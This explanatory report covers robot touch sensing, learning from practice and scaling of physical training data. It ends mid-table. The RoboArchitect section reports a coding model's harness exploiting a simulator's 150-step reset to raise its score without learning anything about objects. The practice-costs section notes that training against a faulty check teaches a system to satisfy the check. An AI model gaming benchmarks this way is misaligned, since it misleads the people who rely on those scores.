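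A robot that always grips hard can hold a steel mug but may crush a strawberry. People grip only a little harder than they must. Gissot-Augurelle puts the safety margin at about 10 to 40% of the grip force and reports that people tighten their hold about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip, sooner than they could react deliberately. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes two pictures in that time. *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, a study of 16 people, traces the warning of a slip to slight compressions of the skin inside the contact area that occur beforehand. The brain can use these compressions without knowing the friction between the skin and the object.

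### Handling objects with numb fingers

People grip objects less reliably when local anaesthetic numbs their fingers. Gissot-Augurelle asked ten adults to hold a 250-gram object between thumb and index finger for 20 seconds, then move it up and down once a second for 30 seconds. They never dropped it with normal sensation, but with both fingers numb they dropped it in 36% of trials, and it slipped noticeably in another 12%.

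Moving an object upwards faster makes it pull harder on the fingers, and people tighten their grip at the same moment instead of waiting to feel the pull. With numb fingers, they still did this with almost no delay, but their overall grip weakened during the trial until the object slid out. Gissot-Augurelle concludes that the brain predicts this pull from its own commands to the arm and needs touch to keep the prediction calibrated. If robots work similarly, one that has learned typical forces from video might handle familiar objects well but fail when the friction is unusual.

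People with numb fingers don't always drop what they're holding. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people lifted a heavier, 665-gram object with three or five fingers. They dropped nothing and gripped about as hard as before the nerve block, but they had less control over the forces that tilt an object. The researchers suggest that remaining sensation elsewhere in the hand and forearm helped.

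Vision can also partly compensate for lost touch. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) numbed the thumb, index and middle fingers of 11 people who moved small metal pegs between a tray and a pegboard with holes half a millimetre wider than the pegs. Everyone finished the task, but more slowly and with altered forces. In one group of five, people's eyes normally moved about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand when they placed pegs, but only 73 milliseconds ahead when their fingers were numb. People also watched the numb hand more closely, even when it was empty. Control injections of salt water in six of the participants did not have these effects.

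A person with an anaesthetised finger can still feel the arm's position and effort. In *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) studied three people who had permanently lost most of that sense as well, throughout the upper limb. All three reported difficulty with everyday manual actions. The human evidence suggests that robots can use sight in place of touch for some tasks, though more slowly and less reliably, and that a sense of force in the arm may be worth having even without sensitive fingertips.

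### Turning contact into data

GelSight, a widely used type of fingertip sensor, has a small camera inside the finger. It works in four steps:

1. The fingertip is a soft gel with a reflective coating. When the robot presses it against an object, the coating takes on the object's shape.
2. Coloured lights shine on the coating from different directions, so each patch takes on a colour that depends on which way it tilts.
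3. An ordinary webcam behind the gel photographs the coating. Software can convert the colours into slopes and add up the slopes to get a map of heights, which shows where the object touches and how deeply it sinks in.
4. Markers on the coating move when the object pulls sideways. Their movement reveals the sideways force, and uneven stretching or a shrinking contact area warns of slip.

*The Feeling of Success* (Calandra, Owens and colleagues, 2017) used a version of the GelSight sensor that took 30 images a second of an area 24 by 18 millimetres, with each pixel covering about 0.02 millimetres. Converting such an image into newtons requires calibration, because the same force dents a soft gel more than a stiff one. Calandra and colleagues avoided calibration by subtracting the image before contact from the image after it and training a neural network to interpret the difference.

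Cheaper pads contain a grid of points whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. They produce a much coarser map, but that may be enough for simple grasping. *The Role of Tactile Sensing for Learning Reach and Grasp* (2025) found that touch mattered for a two-finger gripper with imperfect vision, but fine spatial detail did not seem necessary. The overall direction of the contact force was more useful. The experiments did not cover hands that turn objects between their fingers, which might need more detail.

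A force sensor at the wrist measures the total force and twist between the arm and the hand. It can detect an object's weight or a plug hitting the rim of a socket, but not where on the fingers the contact is. It also can't measure how hard the fingers squeeze an object, because if two fingers press on opposite sides of a box with 2 newtons each, the forces cancel before they reach the wrist. Sensors in the arm's joints measure the turning force at each joint and can detect a bump anywhere along the arm, such as the elbow hitting a shelf, but their readings also include the weight of the arm and friction in the gears.

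To use any of these signals, a VLA has to convert them into tokens, the lists of numbers it also uses to represent pictures and words. A small neural network called an encoder turns each touch reading into one or more tokens, which the VLA combines with the picture and word tokens to choose a movement. *SimpleTouch* (2026) varied the number of tokens from one to 197 per sensor. The VLA in *τ* (2026) has an extra module that translates touch into the numerical form its pretrained model already uses.

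A model may not use the touch tokens it is given. In *VT-WAM* (2026), the part of the model that chose movements relied almost entirely on visual tokens throughout a trial, even while the robot was wiping a vase. The researchers had to add a mechanism that directed it towards touch during contact, and the robot could then detect that it had lost the surface and find it again. If a touch sensor barely improves a robot's performance, the reason may therefore be the model's design rather than a lack of useful information from touch.

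### The same robot with and without touch

Calandra and colleagues had a robot make 9,269 grasps of 106 objects and trained networks to predict, once the fingers had closed, whether a lift would succeed. They tested the robot on 12 new objects, ten times each. It tried random grips until its network predicted success. It lifted the object 94% of the time with a camera and touch, and 80% of the time with the camera alone. The camera-only network sometimes predicted success when one finger wasn't touching the object.

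In *More Than a Feeling* (2018), Calandra, Owens and colleagues trained a network to choose a robot's next grip adjustment, because the robot had needed up to 45 attempts to find a good grip. On a tea cup, the robot succeeded in 95% of 100 trials with touch and 76% of 50 trials without it. They also had the robot use the least force likely to succeed. With touch, its average force fell from 20 to 10 newtons and it succeeded almost as often. With only a camera, the force fell from 18 to 6 newtons and the success rate, already lower, did not drop, so the gentler grip did not depend on touch.

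Both experiments probably exaggerate the value of touch. Calandra and colleagues suspected that their camera-only network did badly because it had too little data, since earlier work on grasping by sight had used 40 times as much. Their camera also stood in front of the robot, whereas many robots now have one on the wrist with a close view of the fingers.

Yang, Tangri and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute addressed the second problem in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026). They recorded about 200 successful demonstrations of each task and trained a small imitation-learning model on them, with and without pressure pads on the gripper. For three tasks, they also removed the wrist camera but kept the other cameras. The table gives percentage success rates from 1,000 trials.

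| Task | Trials per version | No wrist camera | No wrist camera, with touch | Wrist camera | Wrist camera, with touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 60 | 21.7 | 81.7 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
| Inserting a plug | 60 | 15.0 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 60 | 21.7 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 65.0 |
| Inserting a straw in a lid | 60 | – | – | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Placing a block in a tight space | 30 | – | – | 50.0 | 63.3 |
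| Placing a sponge | 25 | – | – | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Placing a rigid block | 25 | – | – | 60.0 | 60.0 |

Touch helped most on the tasks where the cameras had the poorest view. It made no difference when the robot placed a rigid block, and the gains on the other two placing tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Adding a wrist camera reduced the gain from touch on the first three tasks to around 20 points, which suggests that the camera and the pads supply some of the same information. The robot also did better on all three tasks with touch and no wrist camera than with a wrist camera and no touch, though the difference on the plug task could be due to chance.

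In the whiteboard task, with no wrist camera, the robot picked up the eraser in 48 of 60 trials with touch and 23 of 60 without it. Once it had the eraser, it finished the job in 43 of 48 trials with touch and 13 of 23 without it. Yang and colleagues tested one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run per version, so the size of the gains may differ on other robots.

Larger models show the same pattern. Removing the touch module from *τ* cut average success on four tasks from 71.25% to 28.75%, yet the robot still picked up the objects every time. Its failures came afterwards, when it had to use them precisely. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a robot completed 70% of attempts at five tasks with touch and 26% with cameras only. The tasks included flipping a switch and screwing in a light bulb.

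The gain was smaller in *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), which used 20 trials on each of four tasks. Simply adding touch tokens raised success from 58.75% to 68.75%, a difference of eight successes in 80 trials that could be due to chance. A better way of combining touch with vision raised it to 80%, so the model's design mattered about as much as having the sensor.

### How far cameras can go

Most of these comparisons remove touch from a system designed to use it, which may leave it weaker than a good camera-only system. *TacPAC* (2026) makes both comparisons. Its model, which predicts upcoming sensations as well as movements, succeeded in 64% of 100 trials across five tasks, and in 22% with touch removed. π0.5, a VLA that uses only cameras, succeeded in 36% on the same tasks. The full model therefore led π0.5 by 28 points, compared with 42 over its own version without touch. π0.5 also beat a rival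 system that used touch, which scored 22%.

Cameras have also supported much of the progress in general-purpose robot models. OpenVLA, an open model trained on about 970,000 robot demonstrations, takes only images and instructions as input (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026, *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*). This can work because force often has visible effects. Cardboard bends, cloth sags, and a plug that has missed its socket stops moving. A robot without touch sensors can also infer some resistance when a joint stops short of the position its controller commanded.

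Touch may be useful mainly during training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that uses touch to train a model which then works from cameras alone. In simulation, the model inserted a tube in 92% of attempts and lifted a bottle in 96%, but put a bottle in place in only 37%. Changing the lighting hardly affected its success rate, but altering the camera cut it by 19 percentage points on average, and from 92% to 58% on the tube task. The model had apparently learned visual signs of contact that held for only one view. The simulator is a further limitation, because friction and stiffness in it vary only as much as the programmers make them.

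The evidence suggests that cameras are enough for reaching, grasping and placing sturdy objects. The case for touch is strongest when the robot works where the camera cannot see, fits parts together or has to apply steady pressure.

### Wear, standards and missing data

A fingertip sensor wears out because it has to rub against things to work. Calandra and colleagues replaced their gels several times. Each gel gave slightly different images, and at first each replacement made the robot perform worse. After they had collected data with a few different gels, a new one no longer seemed to affect performance. Varied training data can therefore solve part of the problem, but Yang and colleagues report that readings from their cheap pads shifted after replacement. Factory operators would need to know how often they must change the pads and whether they must retrain the robot each time, which success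 rates over 60 trials don't measure.

Standards are a harder problem, because sensors produce different kinds of output. GelSight produces a colour image with more than a million pixels, while each of Yang and colleagues' pads produces a grid of 512 pressure readings about 99 times a second. A model trained on one sensor's output can't simply be used with the other's. The tests also differ, so success rates from different laboratories can't show which sensor or model is best. For example, a touch-based system called T-Rex averaged 48% on the five tasks in *TacPAC* and 29% on the five in *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling*.

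Recordings of touch are also scarce. Karcini and colleagues note that ordinary videos of people at work rarely include force signals. RH20T, one of the larger robot datasets that include force, has just over 110,000 sequences, while Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from 22 kinds of robot in a common format, has more than a million. Developers have begun to add recordings of touch from human hands.

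The shortage may matter less if a model can learn to use touch from a few examples. *SimpleTouch* added touch to a VLA with only 50 demonstrations per task and averaged 77.5% on six tasks, ahead of every other system in its comparison. However, it relied on a touch encoder that already had general training. One of the other systems was trained on a large amount of touch data and often probed an object before committing to a movement, which the researchers consider valuable when contact is uncertain. A model that learns from 50 successful demonstrations may see few examples of this probing.

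### Better handling or better reasoning?

All of these comparisons count completed physical tasks, such as inserting a plug or wiping part of a whiteboard clean. They show that touch improves handling when success depends on contact. They don't measure whether learning from touch helps a model reason better about anything else, including the physics of objects it isn't holding.

There is some reason to expect touch to add little to AI's general capabilities, because much of the information it provides is specific to the moment, such as the friction between a particular finger and a particular piece of cardboard. A language model can already learn from text that talc makes things slippery. It lacks the friction measurement, but that is useful mainly to whoever is holding the object.

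Learning to predict touch could have a broader effect, because a model that can predict how a push will feel must have learned something general about force and material. The results so far are mixed. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling*, success fell from 70% to 42% when the model had touch input but wasn't trained to predict it. In *ForeTac-VLA*, adding prediction to a model that already combined touch and vision well raised success from 80% to 81.25%, or one more success in 80 trials. Even the larger effect was measured on tasks the robot had trained on. To test whether touch improves reasoning, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with touch and one without, then show both of them pictures of objects neither has handled and ask which grip would slip or which box would buckle.

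## How does a robot learn from its own attempts?

Many of the robots in the touch experiments learned by copying people. Demonstrations of box folding show a robot what to do while the fold is going well. Skilled operators seldom tear a wall or leave a flap crooked, so the robot first encounters these problems when it causes them itself. Developers therefore let robots practise and try to use the results, including the failures, as training data.

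### Why small errors grow

Suppose that folding a box takes 20 steps, that one wrong step spoils the box, and that a robot gets each step right 98% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so it ruins about one box in three. To fold 95% of boxes properly, it would have to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same, but a robot trained by imitation usually does worse after a mistake. If it pushes a flap slightly too far, the cardboard bends into a shape that none of the demonstrations contain. The robot's next movement is partly a guess, and a bad guess takes the box even further from what the demonstrations show. Roboticists call this compounding error.

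The damage depends on whether the robot can recover. With the same 2% error rate, a robot that corrects every mistake at the next step gets an average of 0.4 steps wrong out of 20, while one that never recovers from its first mistake gets 3.7 wrong. If the task doubles to 40 steps, the first robot averages only 0.8 wrong steps, but the second averages 12.8. Real robots fall between the two, and operators can help by recording recoveries as well as clean runs.

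Imitation also limits how good a robot can become. *KinetIQ Ascend*, the company Humanoid's announcement of its own reinforcement learning system, states that a model copying demonstrations cannot exceed the demonstrator's speed or quality and never learns the consequences of failure. Developers can loosen the first limit a little by keeping only the fast recordings. The second is harder to avoid, because recordings of successful folds don't show which deviations are harmless and which ruin the box.

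### Practising with a coach

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, published one of the most detailed accounts of learning from practice in November 2025. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) introduces the method by describing how a person learns to assemble boxes. A teacher shows the basics, then corrects the learner's mistakes, and finally the learner practises until the job is second nature. The technical paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), *π∗0.6*, calls the method Recap. From the first demonstrations onwards, it works as follows:

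1. **Demonstrations.** The developers start with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then train it further on demonstrations of the task they want it to master.
2. **Attempts and corrections.** The robot tries the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to fix a mistake.
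3. **Value function.** A second, smaller network learns from all these recordings to look at the scene and estimate how long the robot still needs to finish.
4. **Advantage.** The developers use those estimates to calculate whether each action left the robot better or worse off than expected.
5. **Conditioned policy.** They attach a text label to each action, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and train the VLA on all of them. When the robot goes to work, it always gets the positive label as part of its input, so it produces the kind of action that carried that label in training.

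Steps 2 to 5 can then start again with the improved robot.

The value function is what makes a single verdict per attempt useful. The robot loses one point for every time step it takes, loses a large number of points if the attempt fails, and loses nothing more once it succeeds. The value *V* of a scene is the total the robot can expect from there on. If the attempt is likely to succeed, *V* is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage *A* of an action then compares the value before it with the value 50 steps later, which is about a second at this robot's control rate:

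*A* = (points over the next 50 steps) + *V*(scene 50 steps later) − *V*(scene now)

Suppose the value function estimates that a half-folded box needs another 300 steps, so *V* is −300. The robot pushes a flap into place, and 50 steps later the estimate is 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, because the estimate fell by 70 in only 50 steps. If the flap had sprung back and the estimate had risen to 320, the advantage would have been −50 − 320 + 300 = −70. The advantage can therefore distinguish a helpful push from an unhelpful one, even if a person only marks the whole attempt as a success.

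Amin and colleagues labelled an action positive if its advantage exceeded a threshold, which they usually set so that about 40% of the practice data qualified. For folding T-shirts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% qualified, which favoured the quickest movements. They labelled every human correction positive because they assumed that experts correct well.

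They think corrections alone would not have been enough. Taking over in the middle of an attempt disrupts it, operators are inconsistent, and a person can hardly correct a robot for being slightly slow. Corrections mainly repair large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found, while the robot refines the details through its own attempts.

### What Recap achieved

The robot in the main experiments had two arms, simple two-finger grippers and three cameras, but no touch sensors. Amin and colleagues tested it on four main tasks and gave it more than one round of practice on two of them.

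| Task | What counted as success | Time limit | Practice attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked | 200 seconds | 300 unaided in each of two rounds |
| Varied laundry | A button-up shirt folded and stacked | 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections |
| Double espresso | Coffee ground, tamped, extracted and served without a serious mistake | 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections |
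| Cardboard box | Box folded, labelled and stacked in a crate | 600 seconds | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds |

The paper compares Recap with earlier versions of the company's model and with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task but without practice. The comparison with the unpracticed model is the most informative because it shows the effect of the data the robot collected on the job. Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and shirts the robot successfully completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except the varied laundry.

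In the box-folding task, the robot's output per hour fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. The robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit, and most failures were attempts that ran out of time. That limit is generous compared with the 12 seconds per box that Generalist reports, but Physical Intelligence's robot also had to label and stack the box, and the boxes may have differed in difficulty.

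The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence that a robot can learn from its own attempts. People judged the robot's attempts but did not correct them, so it saw no new human movements, yet its output per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. On the espresso task, just over half of the new attempts included corrections, and some of the gain may have come from those new human examples. The paper does not compare Recap with the simplest alternative, using the same staff time to record more demonstrations.

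Another experiment tested whether practice could eliminate one recurring mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model usually failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned unaided.

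Amin and colleagues also trained models on the same T-shirt data with two other methods. One, which gives more weight to better actions during imitation, produced a reasonably reliable but much slower robot. The other, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), also produced far fewer folded items per hour than Recap. PPO works best with a steady supply of fresh attempts by the current model, which a small number of robots cannot provide. The result favours Recap when data are scarce but does not show that it would do better than PPO if attempts were plentiful.

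All these measurements come from the company. It also reports running the espresso robot for 13 hours and using the box robot to make packaging for a real factory, but these are better evidence of endurance than of how the robot learned.

### Learning the last millimetre

Recap retrains a whole VLA on hundreds of attempts, some of them several minutes long. That is slow when the robot fails only at one precise step, such as getting a screwdriver onto a screw. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a second method, the RL token, for this kind of precise work. According to the company, Recap aims to improve long tasks broadly through large-scale data collection, while the RL token improves delicate movements with minutes or hours of practice.

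In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues keep the large vision-language-action model (VLA) fixed and train two small networks beside it. They first add a small module that compresses what the VLA has computed about the scene into one short list of numbers, the RL token. They train this module by having another network rebuild the original computation from the token. If the rebuilding works, the token must have kept most of the useful information. The two small networks can then learn from the token instead of the VLA's full output, which would take far more data.

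One small network, the critic, predicts how likely a movement is to end in success. The other, the actor, takes the movement that the VLA suggests and edits it. Training pushes the actor to minimize

−*Q*(*x*, *a*) + *β* × ‖*a* − *ã*‖²

where *x* is the RL token together with the robot's joint readings, *a* is the edited movement, *ã* is the VLA's suggestion and *Q* is the critic's prediction. The first term rewards movements that the critic expects to succeed. The second penalizes the actor for departing from the suggestion, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. A screwdriver therefore moves a few millimetres away from where the VLA would have put it, rather than across the table.

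The actor could satisfy this formula by copying the VLA, so Xu and colleagues blank out the VLA's suggestion in a random share of the training examples. The actor must then work out a movement from the scene alone. They also update the networks while the robot is still practising, reusing each stored movement several times. Recap instead collects a batch of attempts, then stops to retrain.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on inserting screws, fastening zip ties, and plugging in chargers and Ethernet cables. After practice, the robot performed the hardest part of a task up to three times as fast. In one of the most dexterous parts, it became faster than expert operators controlling it remotely, which supports the idea that a robot can learn through practice to outperform the people who taught it. A few hours' practice also raised its success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task from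 20% to 65%, though that is still not reliable. RLinf's *RL Token* provides a version of the method for inserting pegs in an open reinforcement learning framework, so groups outside the company can check it.

### A claim from a shop

The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT (2026) claims much faster improvement in a working shop, from 28.6% to 85.7% success within five days. The company introduced a new general-purpose model, GO-3 Preview, at an event in Shanghai on 29 October, and says its training system uses 100 robots.

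Two successes in seven attempts and six in seven would give exactly those percentages, but so would 20 and 60 successes in 70 attempts. With seven attempts on each occasion, luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, whereas with 70 it would be a very unlikely explanation. The percentages also leave out how often staff stepped in to help, which AGIBOT itself says affects a robot's productivity. Without a trial count and an independent test, the claim can't support much of a conclusion about how fast robots learn at work.

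### Changing the code and leaving the model alone

A robot can also improve without any change to its model. A VLA normally runs inside other software, called a harness, which passes it camera images and sends its movement commands to the motors. The harness can also detect that the arm is stuck, run an object detector, or override the VLA and move the arm itself.

Engineers usually write this software by watching a robot fail, guessing why, changing the code and trying again. In *RoboArchitect*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a coding model, Claude Opus 5. The model studied recordings of failed attempts, rewrote the harness and tested the new version. It kept a change only if the success rate on the practice tasks rose, and it stopped after at most five rounds. A complete run took under six hours of the model's time and cost less than $150 on average.

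Many of the repairs are easy to understand. One VLA kept driving its arm into a juice carton until the carton fell over. The new code compared the commanded movement with the actual movement, detected a jam, and lifted the arm clear. Another VLA reached for a frying pan instead of a moka pot because the pan stood where the moka pot had been in its training data. The new code used a vision tool to find the moka pot and moved the gripper there before letting the VLA grasp it.

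The table shows percentage scores for five of the ten VLA-benchmark combinations, on familiar tasks with objects in new arrangements. The VLABench scores include partial credit, and the others are success rates.

| Benchmark and VLA | VLA alone | First new harness | After further revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro-10, RLinf-π0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 40.0 |
| RoboCerebra, SmolVLA | 20.0 | 34.3 | 49.3 |
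| VLABench, X-VLA | 7.3 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
| SimplerEnv WidowX, X-VLA | 0.0 | 77.1 | 87.5 |
| RoboCasa-365, RLDX-1 | 27.9 | 29.3 | 27.8 |
| Average of all ten combinations | 9.7 | 21.4 | 43.3 |

This gain came from trials run entirely in simulation, the coding model's reasoning about them, and the extra tools the harness could call, including object detectors, a grasp planner and depth maps.

On average, about a third of the improvement came with the coding model's first design and two thirds with later revisions, but the split varied by benchmark. On WidowX, the VLA's commands kept the gripper open at every step, so the coding model stopped using the VLA and wrote a program that found objects and picked them up. That first program already scored 77.1, which suggests that the gain came from the model's existing knowledge and the vision tools. On LIBERO-Pro-10, the first new harness around RLinf-π0.5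 brought no improvement, and the whole gain came after the coding model had seen its own designs fail. The later revisions also gave the model more time to think, which may explain some of the gain, and Wu and colleagues did not test a version that revised its code without seeing new attempts.

Some of what the harness learned resembles physical experience. It stored the results of past grasps in memory and learned that closing the fingers at 45% of a carrot's height lifted it, while closing them at 18% did not. But it also learned that one simulator resets the scene every 150 steps and that it should finish placing objects before then, which raises its score without teaching it anything about objects.

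The approach helped most where the VLA had little relevant training. On familiar tasks in new arrangements, a general version of X-VLA with the harness scored 52.6 on VLABench and 87.5 on WidowX, compared with 35.2 and 70.8 for a version trained on the benchmark itself. When Wu and colleagues built one harness for four benchmarks, using VLAs already trained for each, the average score on the standard tests rose only from 45.9 to 47.0.

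### Coding agents with real robots

Wu and colleagues leave real robots to future work, but other groups have connected coding agents to physical machines. *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, a report by The Decoder, describes ENPIRE, a project by researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. Each of the project's eight stations had a two-armed robot and its own coding agent. The agents read research papers, chose between imitation and reinforcement learning, edited the training code, and tested the result on the robot. They shared successful methods through ordinary software for tracking changes to code.

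ENPIRE shows why success in simulation is a weak guide to success on real robots. In one task, the robot had to slide a T-shaped block into a set position. All three coding agents the researchers compared solved it in simulation, but two failed on real robots. The researchers blame variation in friction, the robots' movements and the way the block slides. The code RoboArchitect produced could run into the same problems.

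ENPIRE's best results reached a 99% success rate. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports that this figure allows up to eight attempts at each part of a task. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would succeed at least once in eight attempts 99% of the time. But each real attempt drew on the last failure, so the figure does measure an ability to recover. A factory that gets only one chance with each component would need a different measure.

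Other systems keep the underlying model fixed, as RoboArchitect does, but can explore with real machines. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in October 2026 on RAX, from Nvidia, Harvard and three other American universities. Its coding agent learned to open an air fryer, put in a banana and close the drawer. The agent took 44 minutes and 23 analysis scripts to achieve the first grasp, but once it found a sequence that worked, it saved it as a program the robot could run quickly. In November, Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) described a similar system that stores reusable skills and averaged 91.1% success on eight tasks with a real robot.

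In these systems, the physical trial shows whether the program works, and a language model that learned mostly from text and code reasons about why it failed. That fits the software-first view better than the embodied one. But the software-first approach still needs physical trials, because the agents that solved the sliding task in simulation could not tell from the simulation that they would fail on the table.

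### The costs of practice

A person or an automated check has to judge every attempt. In Recap, people rated several aspects of each attempt, and the researchers combined the ratings into a verdict of success or failure. With the RL token, a supervisor marked each attempt. ENPIRE's agents wrote their own checks after seeing a few minutes of video of successes and failures. The check for inserting a pin combined alignment in the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force. The check for a cable tie needed two camera angles to avoid counting failures as successes. Such errors matter more in training than in an ordinary test, because a robot that practises against a faulty check gets better at satisfying the check, whether or not it closes the tie.

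The scene also has to be reset after each attempt. A T-shirt can be shaken out and dropped back in the basket, but a folded box stays creased and a cut cable tie can't be reused. Recap relied on people to reset the scene. ENPIRE's agents built automatic resets, with some human help at the start, so the robots could continue on their own. Automatic resets work best for tasks that a robot can undo with skills it already has, such as sliding a block away from its target.

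Trying new movements can break things, so developers keep practice cautious. The RL token penalizes movements that stray from the VLA's suggestion, and ENPIRE sets safety boundaries before practice starts. A robot that stays close to what it already does will get faster and more reliable at it, but is unlikely to discover, for example, a better way to fold a box. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that Recap explores little and finds new solutions mainly through random variation and human corrections.

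Practice also takes time. If every T-shirt attempt had run to its 200-second limit, the 600 attempts would have taken about 33 robot-hours, or just over eight hours for each of the four robots. The 1,920 attempts at the box could have taken up to 320 robot-hours. Adding robots shortens the wait, but not in proportion. In ENPIRE, going from one station to eight cut the time needed for the sliding task from about five hours to two. HotHardware reports that the agents also spent more of their computation reading each other's results, and that robots stood idle while their agents were debugging.

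Most of these gains apply to the task that the robot practised. Amin and colleagues trained a separate specialist model for each task, and did not test whether practice with boxes made the robot better at making espresso. The networks trained with the RL token are even narrower. Each experiment used one fixed instruction, so Xu and colleagues left the instruction out of the token. As a result, the part of the system that learned from practice cannot distinguish between requests.

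RoboArchitect did better on this point, at least in simulation. Its average on tasks that the coding model had not seen rose from 12.7 to 40.2. The new tasks used similar skills. For example, a harness developed on putting a spoon on a towel and stacking blocks was tested on putting a carrot on a plate. Its code could transfer because it used measurements, such as an object's height, instead of memorized positions. The results were still uneven. With π0.5 on LIBERO-Pro-10, the revised harness scored 24% when familiar tasks had new arrangements and 2.5% when the tasks were new.

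## How much physical data is needed, and must it come from robots?

A robot that practises folding boxes for several days gets better mainly at folding boxes. To build a model that can attempt many tasks, developers pretrain it on recordings of many kinds of physical work. Collecting these recordings with robots is expensive because each hour of data takes up a machine and usually an operator. Developers therefore want to know how quickly models improve with more recordings, and whether people, simulators or videos could supply most of them.

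### What more data buys

The most detailed figures come from *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the company Generalist in November 2025. It describes models that learned from 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation (work done with the hands) in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. One person recording nonstop would need 31 years to produce that much. The company pretrained copies of its model on different amounts of this data, then gave each copy the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. Generalist then measured how well each copy predicted the next movement in recordings left out of its training.

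The prediction error followed a power law:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^*α*

*L* is the error on a set of tasks, and *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data. *D*_c and *α* are constants fitted to the measurements, and *α* determines how quickly the error falls as data are added. If *α* were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would multiply the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, a cut of 21%. Halving the error would take 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much data.

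In November 2025 Generalist was adding about 10,000 hours of recordings a week. At that rate it would need almost five years to collect ten times its original dataset and more than 500 years to collect a thousand times as much. How much data is needed depends heavily on the exponent *α*. If *α* were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the error.

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it allows the error to fall to zero. People fold the same box in different ways, so no amount of data would let a model predict exactly how the next person will fold it. Generalist uses the curve to forecast how well a model would handle clothes after learning from a billion movement sequences. Such forecasts become less reliable the further they go beyond the measurements.

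Model size also mattered. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist calls this early plateau ossification and notes that earlier research had found it in language models with only around 10 million parameters. It connects this difference to Moravec's paradox, suggesting that physical skill takes more computation than abstract reasoning. The comparison is loose because the robot and language models had different designs and training data. But anyone who had tested only the 1-billion-parameter robot models would have wrongly concluded that more data had stopped helping.

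In stricter tests, the Toyota Research Institute found a similar benefit from pretraining. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compares models pretrained on many tasks with models trained on a single task, using blind, randomized trials in simulation and on real robots. The pretrained models succeeded more often, coped better with changed conditions and learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. Their performance also rose predictably as the pretraining data grew in amount and variety.

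Generalist concludes that the quality and variety of data matter more than the amount. It compared eight pretraining datasets, and on tasks that required dexterity, the best gave about 4% less prediction error than the worst. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, getting the same improvement by adding data would take about 1.6 times as much. But the company doesn't give the datasets' sizes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from quality.

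### Why prediction error is a poor guide to success

Prediction error measures how far the model's predicted movement is from the one the person made. If the person folds the left flap first and the model predicts the right flap, the error is large, although either order may produce a good box. A model can also predict a long reach across the table almost perfectly and then miss the slot by two millimetres, which ruins the box but barely affects the average error.

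Even if every prediction error led directly to a wrong step, success would not rise in proportion as errors fell, and a steady decline in errors could look like a sudden jump in ability. In the earlier example of a box that takes 20 correct steps, a robot that gets 80% of steps right succeeds about 1% of the time. Halving its errors raises that to 12%, and halving them twice more raises it to 36% and then 60%.

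Generalist measured success separately, using blind comparisons on real robots. More pretraining raised the average success rate when the models had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data, so it reduced the need for training on the task itself. But the highest rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from models with the full pretraining and more than 550 hours of task-specific data, about a hundred times as much.

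### One hour on the robot

In April 2026 Generalist announced that its next model, GEN-1, needed far less robot data, only about one hour for each task, after the company expanded the pretraining data to half a million hours. Generalist reported an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

The announcement doesn't say how many tasks these averages cover, but they match the three tasks it reports separately. The table shows percentage success rates.

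| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
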